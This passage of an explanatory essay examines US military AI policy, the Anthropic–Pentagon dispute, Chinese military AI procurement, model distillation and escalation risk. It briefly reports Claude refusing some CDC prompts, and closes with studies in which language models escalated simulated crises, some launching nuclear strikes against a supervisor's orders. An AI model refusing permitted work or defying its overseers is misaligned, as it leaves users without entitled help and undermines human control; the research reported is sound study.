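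The Air Force's reversal suggests the government could not easily do without Anthropic. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reported that contractors could ignore the earlier letter "for now". The National Security Agency, the main US electronic spying agency, had kept access to Mythos, Anthropic's more powerful model. A former official told the reporters that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". Senior officials at the agency argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be much harder without it.

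### Where the courts stand

The two rulings concern different laws, so they conflict less than they seem to. In California, Judge Rita Lin considered Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic and a designation under a law that applies only to defence purchasing. She called the broad measures "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism.

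The government's evidence was thin. Its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after two of the three actions Lin was reviewing. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the Pentagon had installed it, but the government later backed away from this. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it could not trust the company. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the ban, and that one message to Anthropic read "we are very close here".

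The government also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Military commanders would have good reason to worry about software that refuses instructions, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The appeals court in Washington considered a separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Two of the three judges held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The court was already deferential in April, when it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed an active war against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private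 company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it, but don't let the government cut Anthropic off from unrelated business. Neither court ordered the Pentagon to buy Claude, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier.

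In its October petition, Anthropic argues that the Washington ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

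### Who should decide what a model may do

Trump answered that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth told Amodei that no supplier would ever have "veto power" over the Pentagon.

There is a good argument against letting AI companies set the limits on military use of their products. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If every supplier wrote its own limits, a commander might have to compare several contracts before an operation, and a company could add limits whenever it opposed a war.

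Amodei accepted much of the argument. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He made the narrower claim that a supplier may refuse to provide a product for a job it believes the product can't do safely. Refusing on those grounds does not overrule the military.

The comparison works well for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic's main objection was that Claude would make mistakes. It works less well for surveillance. Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but it also thought the law was out of date. Whether the law is out of date is a political judgment, and the government can fairly reply that Congress should make it.

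"Veto" was too strong a word for Anthropic's position. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from, none of whom had raised these concerns. If the agreements with the other eight companies follow Hegseth's January order, they allow any lawful use. The worry about a veto would be more reasonable if all the leading companies insisted on the same limits. Some of their staff might want that, since employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed a brief supporting the company.

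The government could have let the contract lapse and bought from another company, which would have upheld its principle without retaliating against anyone. Anthropic now argues that American companies risk punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A company that has watched the dispute may keep its safety concerns to itself, and the Pentagon would then know less about the weaknesses of what it buys.

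"Any lawful use" is also a weaker promise than it sounds. The directive allows autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. The Brennan Center notes that the military buys commercial data in bulk, including sensitive information about Americans, without a judge's oversight. These purchases may be lawful only because Congress never addressed them. People who believe, as Trump and Hegseth do, that elected officials should decide therefore have a strong reason to want Congress to write clearer laws.

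### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do some of this in its draft of the annual defence policy bill, which it finished on 10 June. The draft would turn the directive's review process into law, so that a Defense Secretary could no longer abolish it alone. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes several further requirements:

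- operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it off;
- systems need a fail-safe that lets a person take manual control;
- the military must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- systems must pass tests in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts;
- a central database must collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- nobody may use AI or autonomy to make a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

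The supervision rule could matter most for drones. The directive allows an autonomous weapon that nobody can call back, whereas the Senate text would require every covered system to allow for supervision. An operator can't supervise a drone once an enemy has jammed its radio link, so under a strict reading, the drone would have to turn back or stop attacking. Under a looser reading, a working link at takeoff would be enough. The Pentagon would prefer the looser reading, which would let drones keep attacking while jammed.

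The records would help investigators. If the rule covers decision-support systems, an officer asked about a civilian death could no longer say that the military has no way of knowing whether AI was involved. The database would also let each service learn from the others' accidents, including near misses that the press never reports.

Other parts of the draft are weaker. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". Its nuclear ban covers the decision to launch but not the choice of targets, which Senator Gillibrand had wanted it to cover. The draft is also less specific about domestic surveillance than bills from other Democrats, so it would do less to address that half of Anthropic's concerns.

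The committee also told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. This doesn't strictly contradict the safeguards, since a country can want both more aircraft and stricter inspections. But officers told to do both will probably find it easier to show progress on expanding use, because they can count the AI systems a unit uses much more easily than they can measure the quality of human judgment.

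The rules largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted them. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee contained a programme for reporting AI incidents, an update of the policy on autonomous systems, and a framework for deploying new models rapidly. In October the Center for American Progress was still pressing Congress to include strong safeguards (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

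The June safeguards were not yet binding on 8 December because there was no final act. That day the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the committee's June draft and the bill the House had passed on 22 July. The House also released a version, and Aviation Week reported that differences remained. The safeguards will become binding only if they are in the version that both houses pass and Trump signs.

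### The office that tests the weapons

Most of these rules depend on good tests, and the Pentagon has proposed to spend much less on overseeing those tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an office independent of the programmes that build weapons. Hegseth had already halved its staff. The Pentagon's 2027 request would cut its budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

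Under the directive, the office approves test plans for major weapons and judges whether autonomous ones have met the required standard. It also decides what data the armed forces must collect after fielding a weapon and how much new testing it needs when its software changes. The Senate draft would also make the office responsible for ensuring that covered systems perform as expected.

Suppose the office can examine 30 systems a year and its capacity falls in line with its budget. It could then examine only ten, while the number of systems would be growing and each would change more often under Hegseth's 30-day rule for new AI models. The directive requires fresh checks on safety features after software changes, so more frequent updates mean more testing.

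Supporters of the cut can reply that the Army, Navy and Air Force run most tests themselves, that extra oversight delays useful weapons, and that automated tools can check a software update much faster than a field trial can. These are fair points about cost and speed, but the tests still need independent oversight. The developers of the V-22 Osprey cut their tests short under schedule pressure, and developers under pressure to field a drone swarm would be tempted to do the same.

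Congress can refuse the cut. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has one section on the office's deputy directors and another on an alternative way of testing selected weapons. If the cut goes through, the officials who approve autonomous weapons will have to rely more on test results from the programme staff who want to build them.

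## Whether the United States and China are arming against each other

Officials who want to shorten weapons testing often argue that China won't wait. If they mean that China is arming because the United States is, they are describing an arms race, and American haste will make China hurry too. They could instead mean that China is arming for its own purposes and would continue whatever the Pentagon did, which would not be an arms race.

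### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and pacifist who also pioneered modern weather forecasting, devised the classic model of an arms race. In his model, a country builds more arms when its rival has more, and also when it has a grievance or ambition of its own. It builds less when its existing arms become a burden. If x stands for American arms and y for Chinese arms, then:

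dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term dx/dt is the rate at which American arms grow. The number k measures how strongly the United States reacts to Chinese arms, a measures how heavily its own arms burden it, and g is its grievance. In the second equation, l, b and h are the corresponding numbers for China.

Suppose both countries start with no arms, a and b are 1, and g and h are 10. The table shows their arms levels in yearly steps, first with a mild reaction to the rival (k and l are 0.5) and then with a strong one (k and l are 1.2).

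| Year | Each side's arms, mild reaction | Each side's arms, strong reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 259.6 |

In the mild case, both sides settle at 20. At that level, each country would add 10 in response to its rival's arms (0.5 × 20) and another 10 because of its grievance, but the burden of its own 20 cancels both. In the strong case, the pressure from the rival's arms always exceeds the restraint from the burden, so arms grow without limit. In general, this happens when k times l is greater than a times b. Two countries can therefore react to each other for decades without a spiral.

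The same totals are possible even if China doesn't react at all. Suppose l is 0 but China has a larger ambition of its own, such as taking Taiwan, so that h is 20. China settles at 20 again, and so does the United States, which still reacts mildly. An analyst who counted only weapons couldn't tell this case from the mild arms race.

If the United States dropped its own grievance, so that g fell to 0, Chinese arms would fall from 20 to about 13 in the mild arms race, but would stay at 20 if China was arming only for its own reasons. When critics of the Pentagon call for restraint, they mostly leave out the question of whether China is arming in response to the United States. Answering it requires evidence that one country changed course because the other did, not just that China has a large arsenal.

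### What the equations leave out

Richardson thought his equations described what people would do if they didn't stop to think. But governments do think, and they are also influenced by domestic politics, which the model reduces to a fixed grievance. For example, China's production of nuclear warheads slowed recently, and in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment suggested two possible reasons. Beijing might feel less threatened by the United States than it did around 2021, which fits Richardson's model well. It might also be concentrating on internal reform after a corruption scandal in its missile force, a reason unrelated to American arms.

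The equations also assume that each side knows what the other has. Suppose that in the mild case American officials believe China has 50% more arms than it really does. American arms then settle at 28 instead of 20, and Chinese arms rise to 24 because China reacts to the real American build-up caused by the overestimate. If each government believed the other had twice as many arms as it really did, both sides' arms would grow without limit.

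In the model, arms grow only when a government decides to build them. But much of military AI starts as a commercial product, so a company that releases a better AI system to win customers can make both armies more capable without either reacting to the other. Both armies can also learn the same lesson from another country's war. If both buy drones because of the war in Ukraine, their purchases will rise together and look like an arms race.

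### What the Chinese military asks for

The best public evidence on China comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. In these documents, China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), invites companies to bid for work.

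The PLA repeatedly asked for ways to detect American ships and submarines and to counter American satellites. This fits its doctrine of "system destruction warfare", which means paralysing an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command posts. The PLA wants AI to help find the weak points. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

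In Richardson's terms, these requests are evidence that l is above zero, but not that it is large. American ships and satellites have been an obstacle to any attack on Taiwan for decades, so the PLA had a reason to look for them long before the Pentagon took up AI. The requests also predate Hegseth's "AI-first" order and the war with Iran, so they can't be a reaction to either. Some might be a reaction to Replicator, the drone programme the Pentagon announced in August 2023, but the collection begins only eight months earlier, so it gives little idea of what the PLA wanted before the announcement.

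Other requests have domestic causes. Probasco and her colleagues think that decision-support systems matter especially to the PLA because it doesn't trust its officers' judgment. The PLA also asked for software to predict social unrest, recognise people by their walk, and score phone users by how many dangerous websites, such as gambling sites, they had registered on.

Generative AI could also make up for a shortage of skills in the PLA. Chinese military researchers have complained that it lacks people who know foreign languages and cultures well enough to write convincing propaganda, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). A main target of that propaganda is Taiwan, and China would want to influence Taiwanese opinion even if the Pentagon had no AI.

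Some of the growth in military AI on both sides may come from the companies that sell it. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. The organisations that won the most contracts were state-owned companies and research institutes with old ties to the military. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two, nearly three quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of those were founded after 2010. Companies bid even for small jobs because a public contract can lead to secret and more profitable ones. In the United States, Palantir and Anduril have similar reasons to want more military AI.

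The PLA also buys what Chinese AI companies happen to make. A report by two US House committees, summarised in ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), found that the PLA uses DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber exercises. The report also cited records of the PLA seeking servers that could run these models for a command system. The PLA has also looked at AI for writing medical records. The committees' chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, so they have a reason to stress the military connection. Still, an army that gets a free and capable model will probably try it whatever its rival is doing, as Pentagon staff did with GenAI.mil.

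### How little the figures show

McFaul and his colleagues counted 1,039 award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 percent. (They give it as 16 percent, apparently by mistake.) Before adjusting for inflation, the value of the contracts rose by 12.5 percent, more than the 10 percent that Wallace associated with arms races. But Wallace's test applies to total military spending, and this is a single year's growth in the contracts that the PLA chose to publish.

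These contracts are a tiny part of what China spends. The 2,090 notices that give a value add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The total is less than a third of the $1.8 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI in 2024 alone. The comparison doesn't show that China spends less, because the Chinese total leaves out every secret contract and more than a quarter of the public ones. It also includes virtual reality equipment and "smart manufacturing", which may not be in the American figure.

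Requests are weaker evidence than contracts, since they show only what somebody wanted. Most were for small projects due within three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons among them and couldn't determine whether the projects produced anything that worked. The documents have since disappeared from the internet, so other researchers can't easily check them.

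In November 2024 the PLA invited bids for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters could not find out whether any had been delivered. An earlier CSET study found 343 AI-related equipment contracts in 2020, but it used a different set of records, so the increase from 343 to 2,857 doesn't mean that purchases grew eightfold.

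### Parades, airshows and budgets

China also showed ground robots, underwater drones and autonomous aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets at a parade in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The aircraft resemble the US Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft, so Chinese designers have probably been watching the American project. But a parade shows only that the airframes exist, not how well the software flies them, and governments hold parades partly to impress their own citizens.

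In its annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), the U.S. Department of Defense judged the AI features that China advertised at a 2024 airshow in Zhuhai to be either aspirational or modest. The exhibits included a model of a fighter that could direct accompanying drones, as well as launchers for drone swarms. Chinese drones that supposedly used AI to navigate generally still needed a person to enter fixed targets in advance or fly them remotely, much like the American LUCAS drone.

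According to the same report, PLA leaders expect the next great change in war to come from "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is part of everything the armed forces do, but they are still working out how to fight that way. They have been studying both sides in Ukraine, and drones and AI appear more and more often in Chinese exercises, so some of this is a response to that war. American forces took a similar lesson from it, and LUCAS is a copy of a drone that Russia uses there.

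China's ambitions are also long-standing. Xi Jinping made "military-civil fusion", the policy of using civilian technology and companies to strengthen the armed forces, a national strategy in 2015, two years before Project Maven. Chinese planners believe that new technologies could let their country overtake the leading powers. In Richardson's equations this belongs in h, the term for China's own ambition, although an ambition to surpass the United States also depends on how strong the United States is.

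China's announced defence budget has nearly doubled since Xi's first full year in power, according to the Pentagon's report, as quoted by Small Wars Journal. That is roughly 6 percent a year before inflation, well below Wallace's threshold. This steady growth over a decade looks more like a long-term plan than a series of reactions to American decisions.

China's announced budget may greatly understate its military spending. The Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy in Washington, estimated that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. The estimate covers all military equipment, including ships and missiles, so it is weak evidence of how much China spends on AI. It also covers only one year, and a country can reach a high level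 of spending by reacting to a rival or by following its own plan. Whatever China's motives, the estimate gives Pentagon officials a reason to worry about their own purchases.

### Whom American officials are reacting to

American officials name China much more openly than Chinese officials name the United States in public contracts. Hicks presented Replicator as a response to China, meant to offset its advantage in numbers. But the programme fell far short of its target, so the United States announced this response long before it had many of the weapons.

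According to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026), the New York Times reported in April 2026 that China's autonomous drones had "set off alarm bells" in the Pentagon, which concluded that it was behind. If so, a Chinese display changed what American officials believed, which is one step in a chain of action and reaction.

Officials' alarm about Chinese drones is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's other statements. Four months earlier, a Pentagon report had called the drones' software features aspirational or modest, and at the April hearing General Caine testified that the United States was often ahead. The report deals mainly with 2024, and Chinese drones may have improved since. Officials may also have been alarmed by how many drones China can build rather than by their software. A parade can easily cause this kind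 of alarm because it displays drones without revealing their faults.

In the same month as that report, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. More than a quarter of the money was for defence against drones, a need that the wars in Ukraine and Iran had made obvious. The Senate committee that wrote the spending bill cited China along with Russia, Iran and North Korea.

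In August Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, warned at an event held by the conservative news site Breitbart that China could overtake the United States in AI. He said that losing the lead would endanger American military and economic superiority, according to *China Could Overtake the US in the Technological Race over AI, the Pentagon Says* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. Michael also thought the outcome might decide whether the American or the Chinese model of development prevailed.

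Michael's warning is conditional, and he gave no evidence about any Chinese weapon. He had also campaigned for the drone budget. He may well have believed what he said, but an official who needs money from Congress would give the same speech whether or not China was speeding up. The warning is therefore better evidence of how officials argue for budgets than of how the Pentagon responds to China.

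### The dispute over chips

The best-documented exchange between the two countries concerns computer chips. In 2022 the United States began to ban exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies responded in ways that the Pentagon's report describes in detail:

- DeepSeek and its parent company stockpiled about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips.
- Huawei used shell companies to obtain about two million chip components from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer.
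- The government put another $47.5 billion into the domestic chip industry.
- Engineers found ways to get more out of weaker chips.

Washington responded on 16 November 2026 by announcing further limits on China's access to chips, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

In the chip dispute, each government or its companies changed course after the other acted, whereas there is little evidence of this with weapons. But the dispute involves trade restrictions and factories, and most of the chips will run civilian software. China also had its own motives, since the $47.5 billion was the third phase of a fund that dates from 2014, eight years before the American ban. The dispute could still contribute to an arms race, because a country that can't buy chips has a stronger reason to build an industry its rival can't cut off, which its armed forces can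 also use.

### How copying a model works

Chinese developers also get around the shortage of chips through distillation, in which they train a weaker "student" model on the answers of a stronger American "teacher". Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, stressed that distillation is a normal technique. Google uses it to make small, cheap versions of its own models. American companies object when a competitor distills their models without permission.

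Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used another OpenAI model to translate them, which produced 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then used these examples to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Because OpenAI had already paid to develop the ability to reason through a problem, the researchers needed to pay only for the answers and some further training.

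The practice has since grown much larger. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. In April 2026 the White House accused groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" copying, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. China called the American position "hegemonism" and argued that American companies do similar things. Moonshot has denied building its Kimi K3 model this way.

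Chinese researchers with military ties also use US AI models to train their own. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one case, reported in the version on the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, a PLA intelligence and cyber unit in Beijing wanted an AI model that could work with sensitive military code, but considered foreign models unsuitable for secret material. The unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, trained a Chinese model on the summaries, and could then run that model entirely inside military networks.

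GPT-3.5 was already old when the unit published its paper in 2025, so the unit was not taking the latest American technology. Some of the other examples involve making a model smaller, regardless of who built it. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone, which could then analyse video and help choose targets even when an enemy had cut its radio link. American and Ukrainian engineers are trying to solve the same problem, and distillation would help the PLA with it even without American models.

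Chinese military researchers also worry about others copying from them. In January a team at the Army Engineering University proposed ways to disguise a model's outputs so that a rival couldn't use them to work out what the model can do.

### How long an American lead would last

Elbaum thinks distillation is a major reason the American lead has shrunk. On one public leaderboard, where people compare the answers of different models, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in 2026. An American official told Reuters that copying was the main cause. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work disagreed and said that better engineering, algorithms and data mattered as much as copying.

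Toner also doubts that copying is the main factor. Distillation can replace some of the work of gathering training data, but a developer still needs chips, engineers and a model to train. Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford project that produced a capable student model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train the Meta model it was based on. The comparison makes copying look cheaper than it is, because the $600 covered only the last step, after Meta had done the expensive training and given the model away.

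Copying can matter to the Pentagon even if it isn't the main cause. A new model gives American forces an advantage in battle from the day they can use it until Chinese forces can use something nearly as good. Suppose a Chinese laboratory needs six months after a model's release to copy the abilities that the PLA wants, and the PLA needs three more months to install the copy. If the Pentagon meets Hegseth's target of 30 days, it has an advantage for eight months. If it takes a year, the PLA can use its copy three months before American forces can use the original. The slow rollout on the Pentagon's classified networks suggests that such a delay is possible.

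Faster American research does not lengthen this period much, since Chinese developers can train their own models on the answers of each new American model once it goes on sale. This weakens the argument for racing ahead with commercial models, but strengthens the argument for installing them quickly. American progress can also strengthen the PLA directly. Richardson's equations have no term for this effect, because in his day a country couldn't use its rival's battleships to improve its own.

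Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon place staff inside the leading AI companies and arrange for the armed forces to get important new models before the public does. Until the public release, rivals would have no access to the models and so couldn't distil them. Anthropic did something similar for security reasons in spring 2026, when it gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations. Delaying public release would cost companies sales, however, and they would want something in return. The armed forces also often take three to six months to approve software, which could use up the whole head start.

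Outright theft would shorten the lead much more. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who steals it gets all the model's abilities at once. Toner warned the Senate that focusing on distillation could distract companies from this danger. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages, and in January 2026 a court convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips.

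Some American advantages are harder to copy, such as the Pentagon's records of real operations, which Hegseth counted among the country's main strengths. The Pentagon keeps these records on its own networks, so the PLA cannot get them by questioning a public chatbot. China has few such records because it has not fought a major war since 1979.

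## Whether military AI makes war more likely

The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for four decades without fighting directly, so even a real arms race need not end in war. People who think military AI makes war more likely usually argue that it could leave leaders less time to decide, reduce political resistance to using force by putting fewer soldiers at risk, or lead governments to field unsafe weapons. In each case, AI could also have the opposite effect and make war less likely.

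### Less time to decide

Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week, according to Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. Officers had to assess each alarm before ruling it out. The Soviet Union had false alarms too. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to assess a warning of five American missiles, but he had time to reason that a real attack would involve far more, and partly for that reason he judged the warning false.

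Suppose the United States and China both let software respond to threats near Taiwan. An American drone swarm detects a Chinese radar tracking it and jams the radar. Chinese software treats the jamming as the start of an attack and fires at the swarm, and the surviving drones strike the launcher. Each program has followed its instructions, and leaders in both countries now have to respond to a battle that neither side's leaders ordered.

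Leaders may also hurry because of what they fear AI can do. Rendall and colleagues describe a worry that AI could find the submarines and mobile launchers a country relies on for nuclear retaliation. A government that believed this might fire its missiles early in a crisis to avoid losing them, even if the belief was wrong. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such a search, but a frightened government might not want to rely on that. A weaker nuclear power might instead automate its decision to launch, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

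AI can also give leaders more time. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, software that cuts the time officers need to confirm the warning from ten minutes to two gives a president eight more minutes. Rendall and colleagues add that AI might be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human judgment.

A government that uses AI to check warnings has more time to decide what to do, while one that uses it to fire has less. But a government can't control how its rival uses AI. Eight extra minutes in Washington would not help much if Chinese drones could sink a ship before anyone had called the president.

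### Fewer soldiers at risk

Leaders usually suffer politically when their soldiers die, so weapons that keep soldiers out of danger could make leaders more willing to use force. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" that would need Congress's approval after 60 days. One of its reasons was that American forces faced little danger. With autonomous weapons, an administration could make the same argument about missions that are now too dangerous for pilots.

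But a leader who loses a machine also has less reason to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If a pilot had died, he would have been under much more pressure to go ahead. Uncrewed weapons may therefore make a first use of force easier but escalation less likely.

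Drones could also strengthen deterrence. Chinese leaders might doubt that an American president would sacrifice thousands of sailors for Taiwan, but they would have less reason to doubt that he would sacrifice thousands of drones. China could likewise use drones to blockade the island at little risk to its own people, though an invasion would still need soldiers.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites survey experiments by Michael Horowitz and a colleague suggesting that nuclear threats may be more believable when an automated system backs them. These threats gain credibility because people have less control over whether to carry them out, which also makes a false alarm more dangerous.

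Cheap weapons may matter most in proxy wars. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to make arming a local ally cheaper and easier to deny, which could draw great powers into more conflicts. To explain why this may not lead to bigger wars, they point out that Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and that its confrontation with NATO countries became much worse only when it invaded openly in 2022.

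### Weapons that fail in a crisis

A government that fears falling behind may field a weapon before testing it properly, and the weapon may then kill people on the other side by mistake. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) built a war game around such an accident. They recruited 214 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where small Chinese militia boats had approached an American carrier group.

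The researchers told each team that the carrier group had a new AI weapon, which was either accurate or inaccurate, with a crew that was either well or poorly trained. The team then recommended rules for using it. In the second half of the game, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and killed members of the Chinese militia. The team then had to plan a response to China, which wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

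China's attitude affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. If real advisers behave this way, warning them that a weapon is unreliable may not make them more careful with it. But only about 24 teams heard that the weapon was inaccurate, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. Because the teams mixed professions, the result also doesn't show how a group of serving officers would have behaved.

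Armed forces have their own reasons to avoid unsafe weapons, since a drone that attacks the wrong ship might attack one of theirs. Kempkey and colleagues think the pressure to deploy early depends on how much speed and capability a government must give up for safety. If a reliable drone is almost as good as an unreliable one, a sensible commander would choose the reliable one. Supporters of early deployment can reply that deterrence may fail while the Pentagon is still testing.

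### Arms races and past wars

Researchers can't yet count the wars that military AI has caused or prevented, but they have counted wars that followed earlier arms races. The best-known result comes from Michael Wallace, whose spending test Scharre used. *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, Wallace multiplied the two countries' rates of growth in arms spending, so that the result would be high only if both were arming fast. By this measure, 28 disputes followed an arms race, and 23 of them became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

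Paul Diehl could not reproduce Wallace's result. In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1983), a reply to Wallace's paper of the same title, he examined major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970 and found that only 25 percent of those that followed a mutual build-up became wars. Almost 77 percent of the wars had no arms race before them.

Critics found several faults in Wallace's method. He never published the data behind his measure, and multiplying growth rates can make one country's build-up look like a race. If one country's spending grows by 20 percent and its rival's by 1 percent, the product is 20, which is higher than the 16 for two countries whose spending grows by 4 percent each. He also counted each pair of enemies in the world wars separately, so those wars supplied most of his evidence. A war between three allies and two enemies, for example, would count as six cases.

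Susan Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tried different measures of arms races on different lists of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link in every combination, and leaving out the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. The table compares typical counts from this debate with a more recent one.

| Count | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
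|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 disputes (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, one version | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, one version | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer data on rival states | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

The difference Diehl found could easily be due to chance, because it is based on three wars. The two larger samples suggest that a dispute is about three times as likely to become a war if an arms race came before it. Even so, roughly three quarters of the disputes that followed arms races did not become wars.

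The link between arms races and war may not be causal. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) wanted researchers to test whether it was direct, indirect or spurious. India and Pakistan, for example, have armed against each other and fought each other because both claim Kashmir, and they would still have had that dispute if they had bought fewer weapons.

These studies also start with disputes, so they leave out any case in which a country was so well armed that nobody dared to start one. Deterrence could therefore have worked many times without appearing in the table. But it doesn't always work. Kempkey and colleagues cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed to defending an ally, and the commitment failed to prevent escalation in 41 percent of them.

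The historical results apply to AI only indirectly, because they are based on total arms spending, which cheap software and drones may barely change.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) used five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. In each game, the same model controlled every country, and each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

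All five models escalated, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game began peacefully. The countries tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. It also describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which 12 newer models behaved similarly and nuclear strikes took place against a supervisor's orders.

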